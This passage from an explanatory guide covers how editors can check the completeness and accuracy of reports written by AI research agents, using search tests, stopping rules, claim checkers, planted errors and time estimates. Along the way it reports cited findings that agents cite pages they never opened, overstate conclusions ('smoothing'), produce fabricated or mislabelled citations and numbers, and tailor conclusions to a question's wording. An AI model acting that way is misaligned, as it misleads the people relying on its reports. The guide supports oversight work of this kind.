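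The estimate can be too optimistic even if the index is complete. Suppose that half of the 100 sources are prominent, and each model finds 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Each then finds 50 sources, with 34 in common on average, and the formula gives a total of about 74. Together, the models would appear to have missed 8 sources when they had missed 34. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work recorded in several official registers, discusses the same bias and notes that researchers can't directly test either assumption.

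Running the same agent twice is an even less independent check, although differences between the reports may hide this. According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), the same agent produced markedly different reports each time it was given the same prompt. But in all nine runs of the test, ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research, so comparing their reports would not have revealed the missing review articles.

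Changing the search engine as well as the model is therefore a better test. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the sources that four AI search engines used for ten prompts. Together the engines used an average of 43.4 web addresses per prompt. ChatGPT used 42.6% of them, Google 24.3%, Perplexity 23.6% and Copilot 11.4%. These figures don't measure missed evidence, because the study counted every address whether or not the page was relevant, and two addresses can carry the same press release. A team should remove irrelevant pages and count copies as one source before comparing engines.

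Using different engines can also make the estimate too pessimistic. If one mostly finds news and the other mostly finds scientific papers, they will share few sources even if together they miss almost nothing. On obscure subjects, the estimate is more likely to be too optimistic. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI engines rely on concentrated, shared sources for these subjects, so agreement between two engines is weak evidence that a search is complete.

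### Searching for the opposite conclusion

The tests so far treat all missed sources as equal, but one study that contradicts a report's conclusion can matter more than sixty that agree with it. Booth's list includes looking for the "disconfirming case", and an AI agent makes this cheap. For Ellersby, an editor could take the draft's main conclusion, that free fares raised ridership, and ask for evidence that they didn't:

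- evaluations of free bus schemes that found no change in ridership;
- towns that ended free fares, and their reasons;
- criticism of the Ellersby evaluation, including its passenger counts;
- other explanations for a rise, such as extra buses or a new school.

The editor should run these searches in a new session without the draft, so that the draft's conclusion can't influence them. In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5 Deep Research presented whichever side of a debate the question's wording favoured. This is a serious fault in a single search, but it is useful when she deliberately asks for both sides.

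Changing the search tool may also help show whether the search missed evidence. *SourceBench* (2026) connected two DeepSeek models to two search tools and found that one tool, Tavily, returned more biased sources, including some that covered only one part of the question. The model without reasoning used whatever the tool returned.

A search for failures will turn up some failures even for a policy that usually works, so the number of articles on each side means little. The editor has to judge the contrary studies by the same standards as the supporting ones.

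Finding nothing is also informative, but only if the search would probably have found a contrary study had there been one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a study exists, and the search would find it 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}\approx17\%$$

If the search would find such a study 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. The editor can get a rough idea of which figure is closer by checking whether the same queries find contrary studies she already knows about.

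### When to stop searching

Reviewers often stop screening after a long run of irrelevant results. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen object that this rule doesn't account for chance or the number of items left unread. Another common method is to estimate the total number of relevant items from an initial random sample and stop after finding 95% of that estimate. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's example, 500 of 20,000 documents are relevant and the initial sample contains 1,000 documents. Reviewers would stop too early 48% of the time, and would have to read everything 29% of the time because their estimate was too high.

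They propose choosing a recall target and a confidence level, then sampling the unread items until the evidence is strong enough. In the example with 300 kept sources and 9,600 rejects, recall is below 95% if the agent missed 16 or more. The chance of finding none of 16 missed sources in a random sample of $n$ items is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{9{,}600}\right)^{16}$$

A person would have to read about 1,640 rejected items without finding a relevant one to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. For a recall target of 80%, about 370 would be enough. A team that can read only 300 should report the lower recall that this sample supports instead of implying that the search was complete.

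Many reviewers re-estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. Lewis and colleagues show that this also makes the result too optimistic, because the estimate fluctuates by chance and the reviewers stop at a high point. In their simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50%. With a sample of 10 documents, the reviewers would stop at an actual recall of about 45% on average. They also describe stopping rules that correct for this.

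Few published reviews let readers judge the decision to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody had read. In 57 of these, the reviewers didn't say how they had decided when to stop, and only seven of the 96 discussed possible biases or limitations. Reviewers may have good practical reasons to stop early, such as a deadline, but *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that they state those reasons and assess the risk of having missed evidence.

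A journalist with two days won't read 1,640 rejected pages. She can decide in advance to stop once she has found the known sources, searched for the opposite of each main conclusion, and run another round of queries with a different tool without having to change any of those conclusions. This rule has no statistical guarantee, but it takes into account what the new evidence contains. Grossman and Cormack point out that a recall estimate can't show whether further searching would be worth the effort. If the 2 relevant items in a sample of rejects repeat familiar findings, the other 62 probably matter less. If either of the 2 contradicts the report, she should search again even if the estimated recall is high.

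### AI checkers and missing evidence

Asking another AI model what the draft is missing would be an easy check if models could reliably spot omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's audit of AI scribes, tested this on medical notes. In 293 pairs of otherwise identical notes, one note omitted a fact established in the consultation transcript. In 202 other pairs, one note contained an added or altered statement. AI judges compared each note with the transcript and were scored on how often they rated the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would score 50%.

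Eight versions of the judge scored 79 to 94% at detecting added or altered content but only 50 to 63% at detecting omissions. Asking explicitly about completeness, asking eight times and letting software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector of omissions.

The researchers got better results by breaking the open question into smaller ones, which gave the model something specific to check. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grades their importance, and a separate call checks whether each fact is in the note. The method flags the note if a critical fact is missing. In the other method, a model with room to reason before answering does both the listing and the checking from a single prompt.

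| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Even so, a note that passes the per-fact method is only slightly less likely to have an omission than an unchecked note. If 10% of notes have an omission, 7.9% of those that pass still have one. Omissions were especially hard to detect when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. Among 57 notes that lacked the main statement of a fact but kept a second mention, the single prompt flagged 4 and the per-fact method flagged none.

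For a research report, the evidence file can replace the transcript. A model lists the important findings in the file without seeing the draft, then checks the draft for each one. This could catch findings that an agent retrieved but didn't use. To catch studies that never entered the file, the list also has to include the known sources and the results of the contrary searches.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same weakness in answer keys written by AI. Models that reviewed the keys noticed planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A reviewer can challenge an extra answer because it is written down, but has to work out the full list again to notice a missing one. Chen and colleagues mostly tested models that answered without reasoning first. When a simple rule defined the full list, letting GPT-5.1 reason first removed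 nearly all of its difficulty in writing that list.

A checker with an incomplete list can perform worse than one with no list. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had four AI judges check whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of which documents had replaced others. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the texts alone. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost detection for three of the judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. A team that gives a checker a list of expected sources should therefore tell it that the list is incomplete.

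Several models together will find more errors than one model. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, run in March and June 2026, the best single system (GPT-5.5 with high reasoning) caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Running the same models three times added nothing. The test didn't measure false alarms, and the more successful systems generally made more comments, so someone would have had to read many more comments to benefit from using them all.

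A majority vote, however, can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If models make similar mistakes when they judge sources, a vote could discard a relevant study that only one of them recognised.

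Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions, including the lack of a statement that a paper's authors had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors ran many comparisons and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it. A checklist item such as "Do the authors state that they reported every measure?" would at least have given the models something specific to look for.

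## Checking each item before it enters the evidence

An agent that extracts evidence from many sources will get some of it wrong. It is best to find those errors before anyone drafts a conclusion, because an editor who learns about Ellersby's extra buses after writing a paragraph on the success of free fares will be tempted to soften the paragraph instead of rethinking it.

An item here is one claim and the passage that is supposed to support it. The procedure below starts with the quickest checks, so that nobody spends time reviewing a source that doesn't exist.

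| Step | Who does most of it | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the source | Software | Invented sources | Real sources that are wrong or beside the point |
| 2. Match quotations and numbers exactly | Software | Altered quotations, miscopied figures | Genuine words or figures attached to the wrong person or thing |
| 3. Test whether the passage supports the claim | An AI checker, then a person | Unsupported claims, many overstated findings | Claims that faithfully repeat a false source |
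| 4. Trace the claim to its original source | A person, helped by software | Distortions in later retellings | Mistakes in the original |
| 5. Look for a retraction or correction | Software | Work that somebody has already withdrawn or corrected | Bad work that nobody has retracted |
| 6. Test independence from other sources | A person, helped by software | Copies counted as several sources | Shared origins that no document mentions |
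| 7. Accept, narrow or reject the item | A person | Items with serious remaining doubts | Whatever the reviewer fails to notice |

The claim that free fares raised ridership by 30% would pass the first two steps, because the evaluation exists and contains the figure. It would fail the third, because the rise was on three routes that also got extra buses. The reviewer could then accept a narrower claim, and only that version would enter the evidence file. None of these steps detects omissions, so the search tests described in the previous section are still needed.

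### Saving and matching

A citation doesn't show that an agent read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two agents that each wrote 65 reports. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Software should therefore download every cited page, whether or not the agent opened it.

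A person should check any reference that a download or database search fails to find, because the failure is only weak evidence that the source is invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases. A more cautious tool, bibtex-updater, declines to judge 12 to 14% of references. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark developed alongside the tool, it detects 82% of bad references and wrongly flags 5.1% of good ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* found that five other tools also misread reference lists and gave inconsistent results.

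Even when a work exists, the software may not be able to get its full text. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks the citations in scientific manuscripts. The tool retrieved the full text of 57.6% of 992 references, including 86% of those in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. Without journal subscriptions, a team working on a medical question will be unable to check many of its claims.

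Once the source is saved, software can search it for a quotation's exact words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. Searching a transcript of Poilievre's speech this way would have exposed the false quotation in The New York Times within seconds. The search can't determine who spoke the words, or whether the speaker took them back in the next sentence.

Numbers are harder to check because the same number can appear in many places. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared numbers in papers by AI research agents with the agents' own result files. Of 211 results that people labelled, 53 lacked proper support. The numbers in 47 of those 53 appeared in the files but described something else. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. A program that only checks whether a number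 appears somewhere in the files accepts 87 to 95% of such errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly different, false numbers. If those match about as well, the original match proves little. The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted far more of the correct results, but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Among results that the researchers had not used for tuning, the program and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

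However, 80 of the 126 results that the program refused to certify were also correct. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a similar problem with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Writers round figures and calculate percentages, so a mismatch is a reason to check the source rather than delete the claim.

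Software is well suited to checking for retractions, at least for papers with a permanent identifier. Corrections to news articles often appear only on the article's own page, sometimes weeks later. An agent that saved the Times article in April 2026 would still have had the false quotation after the newspaper corrected it in May. It makes sense to download every cited page again just before publication and compare it with the saved copy.

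### How well AI checkers work

Two measures describe a checker that looks for wrong claims:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{wrong claims flagged}}{\text{all claims flagged}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{wrong claims flagged}}{\text{all wrong claims}}$$

Low precision wastes the reviewer's time on false alarms, and low recall leaves errors in the evidence.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictions, in 2,500 published AI papers. One model flagged possible mistakes, and another tried to remove the false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them on average. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references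 (53.8%). Because they measured precision on natural mistakes and recall on planted ones, the two figures may not apply to the same kind of error.

The checker in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests claims from deep research reports against the wider literature as well as the cited page. With GPT-5, 87.9% of the claims it accepted were supported (precision), and it accepted 91.9% of all the supported claims (recall). Editors care more about the unsupported claims, and the published accuracy of 87.2% implies that the checker caught roughly 80% of those.

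In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI auditor of legal answers with two law-trained annotators on 148 statements. The auditor was good at detecting weak citations, but its finer labels, such as "partial" and "miscited", agreed only weakly with the annotators' labels.

| Checker | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Mistakes in published AI papers | 83.2% | 60.0% |
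| Huang and colleagues | Supported claims in research reports | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Qian and colleagues | Poorly supported statements in legal answers | 80% | 88% |

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells their checker, tested it on 29,320 claims that people had compared with documents. Two commercial models, each asked once, kept about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 66% of the unsupported ones. If one of these models checked a 200-claim report with 20 unsupported claims, it would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 20 supported claims, so its precision would be about 40%. If 80 claims were unsupported, it would catch about 53 and wrongly flag about 13, so its precision would be about 80%. The fewer errors a draft has, the larger the share of flags that will be false alarms, and a reviewer who doesn't expect this may start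 ignoring the flags.

Hobbs and Hinson's full system adds a third model to these two. It catches more unsupported claims (77%) but keeps fewer supported ones (82%). When the first two models both confidently accepted a claim, which happened for a fifth of all claims, they were right 98.7% of the time. This may be the most useful result for a busy team, because software could clear such claims and leave the doubtful ones to people.

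That test gave each checker the right document. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), checkers were 11 to 31 percentage points less accurate on the same claims when they had to search a full collection instead of a selected one. This is another reason to store the exact passage with each claim.

Requiring the checker to read the source also helps. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 46.7% of the misrepresented citations, still less than half, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning it caught 53.3%, but the best of the other systems did slightly better, apparently because the models already knew that literature. Reading the source therefore probably matters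 most in subjects the models know less well.

The choice of model mattered most in that study. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also found that instructions help weaker models. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. A team should therefore test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

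### Judging origin, independence and the final decision

Tracing a claim to its origin takes more judgement. Software can follow links and find near-identical articles, but a person has to decide which document contains the original measurement and whether a reporter did any work of her own. The reviewer can ask who counted the bus passengers and whether anybody else counted them. Hobbs and Hinson's system is designed to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but they tested it with only one text per claim, so the test doesn't show how well the system recognises shared origins.

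The reviewer then accepts, narrows or rejects the item. A rejected item must be removed from the file that the drafting model can read, because warnings and later checks only partly protected the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

A conclusion can be overstated even when each item of evidence behind it is sound. Singha Roy and colleagues call this "smoothing". One report in their study concluded that three ways of saving computation would together keep a very large AI model fast. The evidence showed that each could save computation in some settings, but nobody had tested them together. A checker that compares each part of the conclusion with its own source could easily miss the overstatement.

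One model collected evidence for each of a report's main conclusions, another collected evidence against it, and a judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence. On one set of research questions, 29% of Luna's conclusions, 60% of Sonnet 5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's scored 3 or more. These percentages are uncertain because, in a human check, an annotator agreed with the judge on only 62% of the conclusions it had scored 3 or more.

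Another experiment supports checking the evidence before drafting. The researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, turned off web search and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 (on a slightly smaller set of questions). Either change alone reduced the share much less. Hirsch and colleagues saw a smaller gain in citation quality when they replaced an agent's notes with excerpts from the sources.

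### Sampling the claims

A team that can't check every claim can check a random sample, using the same calculation as for an agent's rejected items. If 5% of all claims are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all correct is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. A team that finds no errors in 59 random claims can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 random claims with no errors. If one of the 59 claims is wrong, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7.8%.

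These numbers assume a very large supply of claims, such as everything an agency publishes in a year. A single report needs fewer checks. If a report has 200 claims, checking 51 and finding no errors is enough to rule out an error rate of 5% or more. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 155 checks, so the team might as well check all 200. Software should pick the sample, because people tend to choose claims that look suspicious or are easy to check.

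The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim. If she catches only 60% of them, finding no errors in 59 claims rules out error rates above about 8%, rather than above 5%.

Sampling is a poor way to protect the claims that matter most. A random sample of 59 claims from 200 has a 70% chance of missing any particular one. If the whole report depends on the 30% figure from Ellersby, the team will probably never check that figure, and a low average error rate won't help if it is wrong. Before sampling, somebody should therefore identify the claims that would change the planned conclusions if false. The team should check all of those, along with every quotation from a named person and every claim that could harm someone, and sample the rest.

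### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Even experts can be worse at checking than they think. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral researchers to check claims from AI-written reports on questions in their own specialities. The team hid 143 test claims among them and planted an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing condition, in 120 of the tests. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing, yet they classified only 60.8% of these tests correctly.

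Someone who had rejected every test claim would have scored 84%, because only 23 of the claims were true. The experts got about 56 wrong, so even if all 23 true claims were among them, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. An organisation that relies on its reviewers' expertise without testing it could also be accepting false claims.

To estimate how many errors a reviewer catches, a colleague alters a number, a condition or a source in some real items and mixes them with unaltered ones. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 81%. The unaltered items matter because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

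Planted errors have to be about as subtle as real ones. Litvak's first set for his test of AI peer review was too easy, and the models found nearly all of them. The test became hard enough to be informative only when he deleted key sentences from the papers as well as inserting mistakes.

### Designs that encourage checking

There is little direct evidence on how to make people check. The simplest idea is to show the source passage beside the claim, since few people click on references. In RefVerifier, a reviewer who clicks on a sentence sees the verdict and can jump to a highlighted passage in the cited paper. Mocan and colleagues surveyed 11 reviewers about how useful and easy to use they found it, but their opinions don't show whether the display helped anyone catch more errors.

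The display can also mislead reviewers. In full-length papers, RefVerifier's top three choices included the right passage only 68% of the time. Even when the displayed sentence is well chosen, a reviewer may not scroll down to the one that qualifies it. It would be sensible to show the surrounding paragraphs and link to the whole document.

People can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. Huang and colleagues had experts do this, then showed them an AI's verdicts and reasons. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers.

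| Expert's first answer | AI's answer | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The table shows the first round, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The experts usually recognised when the AI had a better argument, and it misled them only four times. When both were wrong, nobody corrected the error. Deciding before they saw the AI's answer may have helped the experts avoid being misled, but the study can't show this because it had no group that saw the answer from the start. The experts also reviewed the same claims again in each round, so the extra time may explain some of the gain.

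The third design is double extraction, in which two people independently copy the data from a source and compare their results. If each gets 10% of the values wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of the values. Just one of them will be wrong on another 18%, and the comparison will reveal most of those errors. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 45 of 48 numbers. When one of them relabelled 20 of his own numbers, he matched his earlier labels on only 15, which suggests that even a second check by the same person can help.

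The second person should work independently, without seeing the first person's values. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Having two people work independently doubles the work, so it makes most sense for numbers that enter a calculation or support a main conclusion.

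### Does checking use up the time that AI saved?

An obvious objection is that all this takes as long as doing the research by hand. Consider a report with 200 claims, 40 of them important enough to go through every step at ten minutes each. Of the other 160, suppose that 16 are unsupported, and that an AI checker performs about as well as the one by Huang and colleagues. It catches 13 of the 16 and wrongly flags 12 of the rest. A person needs three minutes to compare each of these less important claims with its passage. (The times are assumptions.)

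| Work | Claims | Minutes each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important claims, every step | 40 | 10 | 6 h 40 min |
| Other claims that the AI flags | 25 | 3 | 1 h 15 min |
| Random sample of the claims it passes | 46 | 3 | 2 h 18 min |
| Total | 111 | | 10 h 13 min |

Checking all 200 claims by hand would take 14 hours and 40 minutes. The AI checker saves about four and a half hours of that if the sample of the 135 claims it passed contains no unsupported ones. However, three of the 135 are unsupported, and the sample has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. If the team then checks the remaining 89 claims, it saves no time, so the average saving under this rule is only about an hour and a quarter. The team saves much more if it just corrects the errors it finds and accepts that one or two minor ones will remain.

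The AI's work costs less than the time people spend reading its output. With GPT-4.1, Huang and colleagues' checker cost about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for the report. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced this to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, but its most successful version made an average of 51 comments per paper.

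Whether the objection holds depends on how much time the AI saved. If gathering and drafting would take 40 hours by hand and 4 with an agent, the team still saves 21 hours after checking every claim. If the same work would take 15 hours by hand and 2 with an agent, checking takes more time than the agent saved. The team breaks even when the agent saves 4.4 minutes per claim. People who already know the literature may well save less than that, because they can write many of the claims from sources they have read. Work gathered by hand also needs some checking, which makes the comparison more favourable to AI. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, AI still saved time after a person had checked the extracted data.

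Huang and colleagues found that a hard claim can take hours to check, so a few of them can push the total over the time budgeted. If five of the important claims take two hours each instead of ten minutes, the total rises by more than nine hours. The team may still have good reason to check them, because Lijo's threshold for when checking is worthwhile doesn't depend on how much time the AI saved.

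A team short of time can also shorten the report before checking it. Agents tend to include more facts than a reader needs, and the team has to check each one or trust it unchecked. Deleting 60 minor claims first saves up to three hours.
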